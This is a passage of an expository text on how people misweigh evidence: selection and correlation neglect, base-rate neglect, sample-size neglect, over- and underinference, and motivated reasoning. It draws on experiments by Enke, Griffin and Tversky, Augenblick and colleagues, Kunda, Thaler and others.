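In all these cases, people get feedback only on what they try. Avoiding a restaurant after a bad dinner is often sensible, since getting an accurate estimate of its quality is not a good enough reason to eat ten bad dinners. The mistake is to be as sure about the restaurant after one dinner as after ten. A friend who insists on going back can help without meaning to, by giving the person another dinner to judge it by.

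### Ignoring what is not shown

In the restaurant case the diner's own choices cut off the evidence, but often someone else filters it. News outlets report terrorist attacks but not the days without one, and a social network may hide posts that its users would disagree with. A reader can correct for this if she knows how the outlet selects its stories and thinks about what it leaves out.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people make this correction when the rule is simple and they know it. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if needed to reach three. Participants had to pass a test on these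 rules before starting.

In one task the first number was 150, so nearly everyone guessed "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing, and a participant who remembered the rule could work out that both were below 100, and so 70 on average. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110

The average of the four visible numbers was 130, and the median estimate among the 74 participants was 120. A control group of 38 people had the same information, but a 70 or a 130 appeared on the screen in place of each missing number. Their median estimate was 110. Across all eight tasks, the control group's answers were close to correct, while the other group's leaned towards the average of the visible numbers.

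Enke measured this lean on a scale from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for complete neglect of the missing numbers. The two groups differed by 0.4 to 0.6. The averages hide a split between participants. Just over half of those who faced the selection problem answered with some consistency, and 87% of these either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely. Three matching answers out of eight were enough to count as consistent. Six earlier tasks with feedback did not reduce the neglect.

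There are two possible explanations. People may know that numbers are missing but find the correction too difficult, or they may never think about the missing numbers at all. Enke found several signs of the second:

- Almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when he asked for the expected average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it. Most of them could therefore do the hardest step of the correction.
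- In another version, the computer chose at random which four of eight numbers to show. There was no selection to correct for, and participants only had to count each missing number as 100. They ignored the missing numbers about as much as before.
- In a third comparison, every missing number was a 70 for anyone who had guessed "above", but some participants saw easy numbers, such as 130 four times, while others saw awkward ones, such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower with the easy numbers, although the correction was the same.

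The last result points to a cognitive limit. Adding up awkward numbers seems to use attention that people could otherwise use to notice what is missing. The environment determines which numbers are missing, but the control group's answers suggest that the filtering would do little harm if people kept the missing numbers in mind.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, studied an investment game in which players learned from other people's outcomes. Players showed strong selection neglect, meaning they didn't properly account for how the outcomes they saw had been filtered. This did more harm when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because good investors reject most bad projects, so the projects newcomers see look better than the ones they must choose from.

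### Counting the same source twice

Information can also mislead people when nothing is missing but some of it is repeated. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says "guilty". The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the odds of guilt rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If a second, equally reliable witness independently says the same, the odds rise to 16:1, or 94%. But if the second report only repeats what the first witness said, the probability stays at 80%. A listener who can't tell these two cases apart will be too confident in one or not confident enough in the other.

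Enke and Zimmermann (2017), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, examined what people do when they know exactly how reports overlap. Four computers, A to D, each made an independent estimate of an unknown quantity. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: A and B, A and C, and A and D. They could recover each of the other estimates by doubling the average and subtracting A's estimate, so both groups had the same information.

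In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed in the expected direction in nine of the ten tasks. On a scale where 1 means treating the messages as fully independent, Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.05 for the first group and 0.68 for the second. Tripling the payment for accuracy made people work longer but did not reduce the neglect.

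People who double-count A's estimate will err in whichever direction A did. Averaging the four messages gives A a weight of five eighths and each other computer one eighth, when every computer should have a quarter. This makes the expected squared error 75% larger than it would be with equal weights. On any single question, everyone who hears the same source will err in the same direction, so asking more of them won't help. Enke and Zimmermann also ran the task as a trading market, in which participants could see each other's bids and learned the true value after each round. Prices were still too high or too low in the direction expected from double-counting.

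Again, the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The bias disappeared with only two computers and one message, but that test was very easy because the message was itself the right answer. A better test kept the two computers and added two more messages that contained no new information. The calculation was no harder, but neglect rose by about a third of the scale. So the environment creates the overlap, and people seem to overlook it when they have more reports to track.

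People can also make the opposite mistake and give independent reports too little credit. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are independent, given whether a baby has the trait. Piccione and Rubinstein asked people how likely a baby who tests positive on both is to have the trait. The right answer is 98.3%, but most people used a simple rule such as taking the average (45%), the higher figure (70%) or the product (14%). A positive result on test B is strong evidence, even though 20% looks low, because it raises the chance of having the trait twentyfold. The surveys offered no payment for correct answers, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't claim to know how common each rule is in general.

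Averaging could explain both mistakes. When two witnesses each make guilt 80% likely, averaging gives 80%, which is right if one is repeating the other but too low if they are independent. With the four computers, averaging gives the shared source too much weight. People who average the information they have don't need to ask where it came from, which fits Fiedler's view. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, similarly cites work showing that people tend to treat a sample as if it represented the whole.

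### Prompting people to think about the missing data

If people neglect missing data because they don't think of it, a reminder should help. Enke added a one-sentence hint to the instructions and the screen, telling participants to also pay attention to the numbers they had not seen. Median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10, but average neglect fell only from 0.50 to 0.30, so some people still could not make the correction, or did not try.

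Enke and Zimmermann used a less direct prompt. They gave each person some tasks with overlapping messages and some with independent ones, and said which kind each task was. Average neglect on the overlapping tasks fell from about 0.54 to about 0.29. Most people now answered correctly, so the remaining neglect probably came from a minority. These participants also had to practise working out both kinds of message beforehand, which may have helped as much as the contrast between tasks did.

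Warnings were much less effective in *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*. Participants estimated health risks, such as the chance that a drug addict has HIV, and could use advice from experts. They read how each expert had gathered the sample behind the advice. Some samples were seriously biased, as a study of addicts would be if it recruited half of them from an HIV clinic. Advice strongly influenced participants' estimates whether or not the sample was valid. This was true even when they compared good and bad samples side by side, when they believed the advice was invalid, and after the experimenters had fully explained what was wrong with it.

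The results may differ because Enke's participants knew how many numbers were missing and could work out what they were likely to be, so the hint led them to a better answer. People who learn that a study is worthless have no better figure to use instead, and may find it hard to forget the one they have seen. If this explanation is right, telling readers that a source is selective will help them less than telling them what it left out.

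## How limited attention and computation distort the weighing of evidence

People also misjudge evidence that is complete, unfiltered and in front of them. In two well-known problems, they seem to do so in opposite directions.

Ward Edwards described one such distortion in 1968. One urn contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red urn at about 70% or 80%, but it is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so four more red chips than blue give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

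The other is the cab problem. The odds that the cab was Blue start at 15 to 85. A witness who is right 80% of the time says it was Blue, which multiplies the odds by 4, giving 60 to 85, or a 41% chance. According to Benjamin, when Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high school graduates, 36% of them answered 80%, the most common answer, and only about 10% came close to 41%. Others have found the same thing many times, even when only 1% of the cabs were the colour the witness named and the correct answer was about 4%.

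So people seem to trust evidence too little when it comes from an urn and too much when it comes from a witness.

### Separate weights for evidence and base rates

The contradiction disappears once the two ingredients of Bayes' rule have separate weights. The economist David Grether introduced the usual equation in 1980:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

A Bayesian has c = 1 and d = 1. Someone with c below 1 underinfers, treating the evidence as weaker than it is, and someone with c above 1 overinfers. Someone with d below 1 shows base-rate neglect, treating the base rate as less informative than it is.

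In Edwards's problem the urns start out equally likely, so the log prior odds are zero and d has no effect. An answer of 75% means that c is about 0.32. In the cab problem, an answer of 80% fits c = 1 and d = 0. With those weights, the person weighs the testimony correctly but ignores the base rate, so her belief moves too far. The physicians who answered 75% to Eddy's mammogram problem may have done much the same, since their answer fits c = 1 and d = 0.22. Other pairs of weights also fit the cab and mammogram answers, so experimenters have to vary the evidence and the base rate separately to find the right pair.

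Benjamin pooled the results of experiments with urns, decks and similar devices. His averages are nearly all well below 1:

| Type of experiment | c (evidence) | d (base rate) |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All at once, with pay for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| A single draw | 0.70 | not estimated |
| Evidence in sequence | 0.53 | 0.88 |

People tend to underweight both new evidence and prior probabilities. Benjamin treats the two weights, c for the evidence and d for the priors, as descriptions of behaviour in a given problem. They vary a lot between problems, and they also vary between people. In several experiments that presented evidence in sequence, a third to a half of participants didn't change their answer at all after new evidence.

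Base-rate neglect can make people jump to a conclusion after one surprising report, but it can also keep them unsure after many consistent ones, because each conclusion becomes the prior for the next signal. Suppose that each signal is right 60% of the time and that all of them point the same way. A Bayesian who starts at even odds is 98% sure after ten signals. Someone with the average weights for sequences, 0.53 on the new signal and 0.88 on the prior, discounts her old evidence again at every step, so her confidence levels off at 86% however many signals arrive.

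These averages don't explain why people answer 80% in the cab problem. With c = 0.70 and d = 0.60, the answer would be 48%, which is not far from correct. People who answer 80% depart more drastically from the correct weighting than the average participant in an urn experiment does.

### Why people drop the base rate

Kahneman and Tversky told participants that a man called Jack came from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave a description of him that suited an engineer. One group of participants read that there were 70 engineers, and another that there were 30. Under Bayes' rule, the two groups' odds that Jack was an engineer should differ by a factor of 5.4, however they interpreted the description. Their answers averaged 55% and 50% across Jack and four similar descriptions, so their odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. Kahneman and Tversky originally argued that people had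 judged how much Jack resembled an engineer, which doesn't depend on the number of engineers in the group.

Participants understood the base rates, since they gave the right figures when they had no description. But when they read a description of a man called Dick that fitted both professions equally well, the median answer in both groups was 50%. Later experiments with useless descriptions have had mixed results, so this finding is less secure than the one about Jack.

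Resemblance can't fully explain why people neglect base rates, because they also do so in the cab problem, which involves no stereotype. Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case at hand, and use the less relevant part only if they have nothing better. In the cab problem, the witness's report seems more relevant because it is about this particular cab, while the 15% describes all the cabs in the city. Nisbett and colleagues' explanation, that vivid details draw attention away from dull statistics, doesn't help much here because the witness's reliability is also a statistic.

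Versions of the problem that change the story but keep the same calculation provide good evidence for her view. In one version, participants learn that cabs of the more common colour are involved in 85% of cab accidents, which suggests that their drivers are more dangerous. Far fewer people then ignore the base rate. In another, the witness didn't see the cab but heard an intercom, which 80% of the cabs of the rarer colour have and 20% of the others. This clue is about as general as the base rate, and the neglect largely disappears. The difficulty of the arithmetic may still matter, but it is the same in every version, so it can't explain why the story makes such a difference.

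Relevance does not easily explain some other results, however. Griffin and Tversky (1992) told participants that one of two hypotheses had a 90% prior probability, which was plainly relevant. Participants then saw ten draws, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true hypothesis. When the draws split five to five, they favoured neither hypothesis, so the right answer was still 90%, but the median answer was 60%. When six draws supported the likelier hypothesis, the median was 70% and the right answer was 95%. When seven did, the median was 85% and the right answer was 98%. Both medians were below the 90% that the base rate alone justified, even though the draws supported the likelier hypothesis.

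They may have been averaging. Someone who has a prior of 90% for a hypothesis and sees that 60% of the draws support it might choose a figure in between, much as people averaged the two test results in Piccione and Rubinstein's genetic problem.

Even an empty piece of evidence can have this effect. Troutman and Shanteau showed participants two beads that favoured one of two boxes, and average confidence in that box was 69.9%. The experimenter then "drew" no beads and asked again, and average confidence fell to 66.9%. When the empty draw came first, participants stayed at 50%, so they knew that it meant nothing. Being asked again may have suggested that they ought to change their answer. But if the result is genuine, revising a belief is enough in itself to weaken the influence of earlier evidence.

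So no single explanation accounts for every case of base-rate neglect. Resemblance fits Jack, relevance fits the cabs, and averaging fits the ten draws.

### Strength against weight

People also neglect sample size. Kahneman and Tversky described two decks of cards to participants, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third. When a sample contained four *a*'s and two *b*'s, the median estimate that it came from the first deck was 68%. With eight and four, or forty and twenty, it was 70%. The correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. The strength of the evidence from such decks depends on the difference between the two counts, but participants seem to have looked only at the proportion of *a*'s, two thirds every time. For the same reason, two *a*'s out of two feel far more convincing than 51 out of 100, although they are equally strong evidence.

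Griffin and Tversky turned this into a general theory. People form an impression from the strength of the evidence (how extreme it looks), then adjust it too little for the evidence's weight (how much credence it deserves). For example, a perfect restaurant score from three reviews has more strength but less weight than a slightly lower score from two thousand.

Griffin and Tversky tested the theory with samples of 3 to 33 draws and estimated how strongly people's answers responded to the proportion and to the sample size. A Bayesian would score 1 on both. They reported 0.81 for proportion and 0.31 for size. Benjamin could not reproduce these figures from their published medians, which gave him 1.02 and 0.17. But his pooled data from many experiments gave similar estimates of 0.85 and 0.41. With a score of 0.41 for size, doubling a sample while the proportion stays the same raises the perceived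 log odds by a third, when it should double them.

Griffin and Tversky also found overinference from samples of three and five. They suggested that this could explain why scientists conclude too much from small studies. Benjamin is unconvinced, because other experiments generally find underinference from samples that small. He also notes that the scientists' studies had between 15 and 100 participants, and Griffin and Tversky mostly found underinference in that range.

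The neglect of sample size may begin before people weigh the evidence, when they estimate how likely each sample is. Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students how likely each possible sample from an urn was. For three draws the students were about right, but for five and especially eight they spread the probabilities too evenly, as if lopsided mixtures were nearly as likely as typical ones. When they judged which urn a sample came from, their answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives for those mistaken estimates. A similar study of 17 students had the same result. Both studies are tiny, but they suggest that people may combine likelihoods fairly well and go wrong in estimating them.

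This can't explain why people underinfer from a single draw, because the chance of drawing a red chip needs no calculation when 70% of the chips are red.

### Rough guesses about the strength of evidence

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) offers an explanation that covers single draws. People often know whether a piece of news makes an outcome more or less likely, but not how much it should change their estimate. An employee knows that praise from her boss improves her chances of promotion, but she can only guess by how much.

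Their measure of the true strength of a signal, S, is the size of its log likelihood ratio. For a signal that is right with probability p, this is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The person makes a rough estimate of S, which is correct on average but noisy. Because she is at least partly aware that it is rough, she moves it towards the strength she would expect from this sort of evidence in general. Under some assumptions about the shape of the errors, her average perception is

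perceived strength = k × S^β

The exponent β depends on how precise her estimates are. If v is the variance of log strength among the signals she might meet and e is the variance of the error in her log estimates, then β = v ÷ (v + e). With perfect estimates β is 1, and she behaves like a Bayesian. As her estimates get worse, β approaches 0, and she treats all evidence as equally strong. When β is between 0 and 1, she overinfers from signals whose strength S is below k^(1/(1 − β)) and underinfers from stronger ones.

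To test this, Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. The card was a signal of which deck had been chosen, and its reliability ranged from 50.5% to 95.3%. Earlier experiments that showed people one such signal had never used reliabilities below 60%, so they could easily have missed any overinference from weak evidence.

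The estimates were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, the same as in a 2023 draft of the paper. They imply the following:

| Reliability of the signal | Participants treat it as | Weight relative to a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

The overinference is small, at 1.5 percentage points for a 55% signal, compared with an underinference of 7 points for a 90% signal. But small errors could accumulate. Ten independent 55% signals in the same direction justify 88% confidence, and someone who overinferred from each one by 1.5 points and then combined them would reach 93%. When participants could pay for information, they also bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

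People who see a nearly uninformative card don't seem to be just naming a round number on the correct side of 50%. The results were similar in a second experiment with 500 people, where the prior was sometimes a third or a quarter. When the decks were identical, so that the card gave no information, 96% of answers were exactly 50%. Motives are also an unlikely cause, because people have no reason to care whether a card comes from a green deck or a purple one.

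In the third experiment, Augenblick and colleagues used basketball instead of cards. They asked 500 fans for a team's chance of winning after each of a series of made and missed shots, and compared the answers with those of a calculator based on past games. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, and fans gave such events about 1.6 times the proper weight. They gave events in the fourth quarter less than two thirds of the proper weight. The estimates here were k = 0.40 and β = 0.41, which put the switch from overweighting to underweighting at the strength of a 55% signal, compared with 64% in the first card experiment and 68% in the second. The switch therefore doesn't happen at a fixed strength of evidence. The theory allows for this, since the strength people expect should depend on the kind of evidence, but it doesn't predict where the switch will be in a new setting.

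If imprecise estimates are the cause, people who estimate better should show less of the effect. Augenblick and colleagues gave participants a cognitive reflection test of three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The weight people gave a signal fell by about 0.18 for each unit of strength among those who got every question right, and by about 0.48 among those who got all three wrong. This decline also shrank with experience. In the first experiment, the fitted trend went from about 0.53 in the first round to 0.07 in the twelfth and last. In the second, more than half of the decline remained after fifteen rounds.

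People whose weights varied more from question to question also showed a larger effect. This correlation is weaker support than it seems, because anyone who overweights weak signals and underweights strong ones will, by definition, have variable weights.

### Betting and financial markets

Professional traders have more practice and more money at stake than the participants in a card experiment, but their errors are hard to measure because nobody knows how strong each piece of news was. Augenblick and colleagues address this problem using a property of Bayesian beliefs. If p is the probability of an event, p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about it. For a Bayesian, the expected squared change in p must equal the expected fall in this uncertainty. Suppose a team's chance of winning is 50%, and the next piece of news will move it to 60% or 40% with equal probability. The squared change is 0.01,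 and the uncertainty also falls by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24.

If a price rises three points on meaningless news and then falls three points, it has moved without any reduction in uncertainty. Too much movement relative to the drop in uncertainty is therefore a sign of overreaction, and too little is a sign of underreaction. Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until the outcome as a stand-in for the strength of news, since today's events usually reveal more about tomorrow than about three months from now.

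The researchers examined more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events between 2006 and 2014. In all five sports, the odds moved too much early in the game and too little near the end. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when it came for the fans in the experiment. Options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018 followed the same pattern. Their implied probabilities moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry, then too little.

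Base-rate neglect could also cause some of the excess movement, and so could random jitter in the prices, which would be most noticeable when there was little real news. But jitter can only add movement, so it can't explain why prices moved too little near the end. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, although adjusting for this made little difference to the options results. The market data suggest that the pattern persists when stakes are high, but the experiments are better evidence of its cause.

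### When the pattern breaks

The theory assumes that people know which way the evidence points. A cautious person who doesn't know this will move her estimate towards no change, rather than towards a typical strength, and will usually underinfer. Enke and Graeber developed a model of this kind. People may also ignore very weak evidence, in which case they can't overinfer from it.

A third exception arises when the strength of the evidence depends on several features at once. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people start from what they have experienced in similar problems and adjust for each feature only as far as they attend to it. If they neglect one feature, they show the familiar pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones. But neglecting one feature can also make them too sensitive to another,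 so they may overreact to strong signals as well.

An earlier version, Bastianello and Imas's *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (2025), shows how this can happen. Participants saw a firm's profits and had to forecast them. A surprise in this month's profits matters more for next month's if profits are persistent, meaning that a large share of each surprise carries over. The estimates suggest that forecasters assumed a persistence of 0.9 by default and gave the true figure a weight of only 0.4. If the true persistence was 0.1, they would behave as if it were

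0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58

A surprise of 10 should raise the next forecast by 1, but it would raise people's forecasts by 5.8. A surprise of 20 should raise the next forecast by 2, but it would raise theirs by 11.6. When the evidence is twice as strong, the overreaction also doubles, from 4.8 to 9.6. These figures leave out people's smaller neglect of the size of the surprise. When extra questions drew attention to persistence, people became more sensitive to it and less sensitive to the size of the surprise, as one would expect if they had limited attention to divide.

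The question people are asked also matters. Other participants saw the same kind of profits but judged whether the firm was good or bad. This task tended to remind people of coin flips, where one toss doesn't affect the next, while forecasting reminded them of companies. People judging the firm assumed a persistence of about 0.6 and paid no measurable attention to the true figure.

Attention to particular features also explains the cab problem better than imprecision about strength does. If the card experiment's estimates applied here, people would treat the witness as slightly less reliable than 80% and, if they used the base rate correctly, would answer 35%, which is below the correct answer. The typical mistake is to answer 80%, which is far above the correct answer and is one of the two figures in the problem rather than a compromise between them. Augenblick and colleagues point out that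 a problem with only a few numbers may lead some people to focus on the prior, some on the signal and some on both. In 2023, Bordalo and colleagues found that answers bunched in this way and changed between problems with the same correct solution.

An average d of 0.60 may therefore describe few people, if some use the base rate properly and others leave it out. The average can also change greatly with how the problem is presented. It was 0.98 in the second card experiment, where participants could see that the green deck was one of two, three or four decks.

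## How wanting a conclusion changes the weighing of evidence

People often ignore the base rate in the cab problem, but they may use it when it helps their side. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes a similar problem in which some participants answered as though they were the lawyer for a company with green cars, which gave them a reason to conclude that the car was not green. When the base rate of green cars was low, these participants used it and gave considerably lower estimates of the probability that the car was green than people usually do.

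This looks like motivated reasoning, in which what people want to be true shifts their conclusions. Here the motive apparently improved the answer. But the "lawyers" may instead have thought harder about the whole problem. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to show that they ignore the base rate when it counts against their client.

### Building a case for the preferred conclusion

Kunda argues that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince an impartial observer, and accept it only if they can find enough support. Their wishes affect which memories, facts and rules come to mind while they build the case. They feel objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind.

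In one study behind this account, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some people to think that extraversion was beneficial and others to think that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait. But the extraverts rated themselves considerably more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to value. In a related study, people who had learned to value introversion recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and tended to recall them first.

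Experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own views or self-image, show a similar limit. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable. They later rated it at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 for people who had not praised it. Their opinion had moved towards what they had said but was still much less enthusiastic. Kunda argues that this happened because they searched their memories for signs that they had liked the task and found only a few.

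### Stricter tests, selective memory and distrust

People may demand more of unwelcome evidence before accepting it. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

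Rechecking only unwelcome results leads to errors even when people read every result correctly. Suppose a test misses 20% of the people who have a disease, and its errors are independent. If everyone who tests positive takes the test again and believes a negative second result, the first test will miss 20% of ill people and the second will miss another 16%, for a total of 36%.

Waiting longer is not necessarily a sign of bias, however. People who feel healthy have good reason to think they don't have a dangerous deficiency, and a surprising result deserves a second look. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people also spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, and judged them weaker. That could be because the arguments were unwelcome or because they seemed unlikely to be right.

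People's memories can also be biased towards the conclusion they prefer. People told that brushing their teeth was bad for them reported having brushed less often in recent weeks than people told that it was good for them, and a study of caffeine had a similar result. But people don't generally remember agreeable information better. Hahn and Harris cite a meta-analysis by Eagly and colleagues in which the average effect was zero, and 40% of the studies found better memory for disagreeable information. One possible reason is that people study opposing arguments closely to refute them.

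People may remember good feedback about themselves better than bad. In a 2020 experiment, the economist Florian Zimmermann told people how they had done on an intelligence test. A month later, good results still affected their beliefs about their performance, but the effect of bad results had faded.

People can also avoid a conclusion by doubting its source. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Holt told people that they had done well or badly on a test of social sensitivity, then showed them one study that found the test valid and another that found it invalid. Those told they had done well thought the study that found the test valid was better conducted than the other, while those told they had done badly thought it was worse. Kunda admits that this may not be due to motive, since people with good evidence that they are socially sensitive are right to doubt a test on which they score badly.

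She tried to remove this problem in her own experiment, in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men who were heavy and light consumers were equally convinced, although they presumably differed in their beliefs about caffeine just as the women did. The difference among women also appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious. This is better evidence of motive, because the effect depended on how much people had to lose. The inference still depends on men and women having begun with similar beliefs.

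### Does mixed evidence drive people apart?

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes an experiment with 48 undergraduates, some of whom supported capital punishment and some of whom opposed it. They read two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters crime and the other finding that it does not. Each side was more critical of the methods in the study it disagreed with, complaining of small samples or missing controls, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation. After reading both studies, the two sides reported being further apart than before.

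Kunda points out that when the students had read only one study's findings, and no criticisms of it, both sides moved towards its conclusion. They dismissed the unwelcome study only once they had read criticisms that gave them a reason to do so. However, the experimenters supplied these criticisms, and the students might not have thought of them unaided.

The evidence that the students moved apart is weaker than the evidence that they judged the studies differently. Lord and colleagues relied on students' own reports of how their attitudes had changed, and people may misremember what they thought an hour ago. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation, and also found polarisation when people reported how their views on capital punishment had changed. The 1996 article *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* separates people who move from a moderate position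 to an extreme one from those who start out neutral and form a moderate opinion. It concludes that people do sometimes move from moderate to extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often. It also suggests that thinking about the topic may be enough to cause both kinds of change, with little contribution from the evidence itself.

Everyone in the 1979 study read one report on each side, so the effect of each report could not be isolated. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, solved this by randomly varying the mix of evidence people saw. In three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, they found no convincing case of backlash, in which evidence against a view strengthens it. In the capital punishment experiment, each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about 0.50 on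 a seven-point scale, and each report in favour raised liberals' belief by about 0.30. The reports that each group presumably preferred had smaller effects, of 0.11 for conservatives and 0.18 for liberals. These estimates are rough, since the analysis included only 121 conservatives, but they give no sign that people resisted unwelcome evidence. Guess and Coppock later published an *Errata* note with eight corrections, none of which changes their conclusions.

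People can therefore criticise an unwelcome study harshly and still be moved by it.

### Distrust without a motive

The harsh criticism may itself be reasonable. Hahn and Harris argue that when evidence comes from a source that could be wrong, a surprising report should lower trust in the source as well as belief in the claim. Suppose that a study is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound study always gets the right answer, and a flawed one is right half the time by luck. Two people read a study reporting that capital punishment does not deter crime. One was already 90% sure that it does, and the other thought there was only a 10% chance. Neither cares what the answer is, and both follow Bayes' rule:

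| | Believer in deterrence | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that capital punishment deters, before | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the study is sound, before | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after | 17% | 64% |
| Chance that capital punishment deters, after | 75% | 4% |

The believer now thinks the study is probably flawed, because she thought a sound study had only a 10% chance of reaching this result. An experimenter who saw only the two ratings of the study, 17% and 64%, might conclude that both people were defending their opinions.

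But the example also shows a limit to the objection. Both people divide their odds of deterrence by three after reading the report, so they agree about how strong the evidence is, although they disagree about whether the study is sound. If another team then reported that capital punishment does deter crime, both people would multiply their odds by three and be back where they started. They would move apart only if they had trusted the two teams differently from the outset, perhaps because of what the teams had said on other subjects.

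They could also move apart through a reasoning error, even if neither wants a particular conclusion. Suppose the believer uses her opinion to judge how sound each study is, then treats those judgements as settled facts and uses them to update her opinion. This counts her opinion twice, so after reading both studies she goes from 90% sure to 97% sure. A sceptic who makes the same mistake goes from 10% to 3%.

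Hahn and Harris add that distrusting sources that say surprising things can make people more accurate on average. They cite a simulation by Olsson in which Bayesian agents learned from the world and from one another. Most converged on the truth, but some ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed, which shows that a group can polarise even when most of its members are right.

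Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raise the same problem for political experiments in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. A typical experiment randomly assigns Democrats and Republicans to read evidence for or against a policy and compares their ratings of it. This randomises the evidence but not the motive. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want to believe, and either difference could explain the ratings.

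### Trust in news that contains no information

An experiment can avoid the problem by giving people evidence that their existing beliefs make neither likely nor unlikely. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) found a way to do this for almost any question with a numerical answer. For example, he told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Participants had to give their median, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

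A computer then told each participant that the true answer was higher or lower than this number. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants did not know which source had sent the message, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

Someone who thinks that the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess learns nothing about the source from either message. Thaler's model of a motivated reasoner adds one term to Bayes' rule:

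log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × (m<sub>true</sub> − m<sub>fake</sub>)

The odds are the odds that the message is true. The two values of m measure how attractive it would be for the message to be true or fake, and φ measures how susceptible the person is to such motives. The likelihood ratio is one, so its logarithm is zero. A person who underinfers, neglects base rates or favours what she already believes will therefore give the same answer after "higher" as after "lower", unless the last term, which represents motives, differs between the two messages.

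Thaler analysed the answers of 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they rated messages favouring their party's position as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, they trusted messages about 4 points less than welcome political ones and 5 points more than unwelcome ones. The main results held when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants.

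The 9-point gap is modest. Average trust was about 57%, so people treated the two messages as if their likelihood ratios differed by a factor of about 1.45, when they should not have differed at all. But the gap made people trust the wrong source more on political topics, where they rated Fake News as 6 points more likely to be true than True News. Their original guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they preferred, so a false message, which pointed further in that direction, was often the one they wanted to hear.

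Participants might have rated messages as true merely to express support for their party. But half of them could also revise their original guess and earn points for accuracy, and they were more likely to follow a message that favoured their party, which suggests that they believed it. It is harder to rule out that some people guessed hastily at first and then, on reflection, moved closer to their party's position without any motive. Thaler found that people spent about the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), which counts against this explanation but doesn't exclude it.

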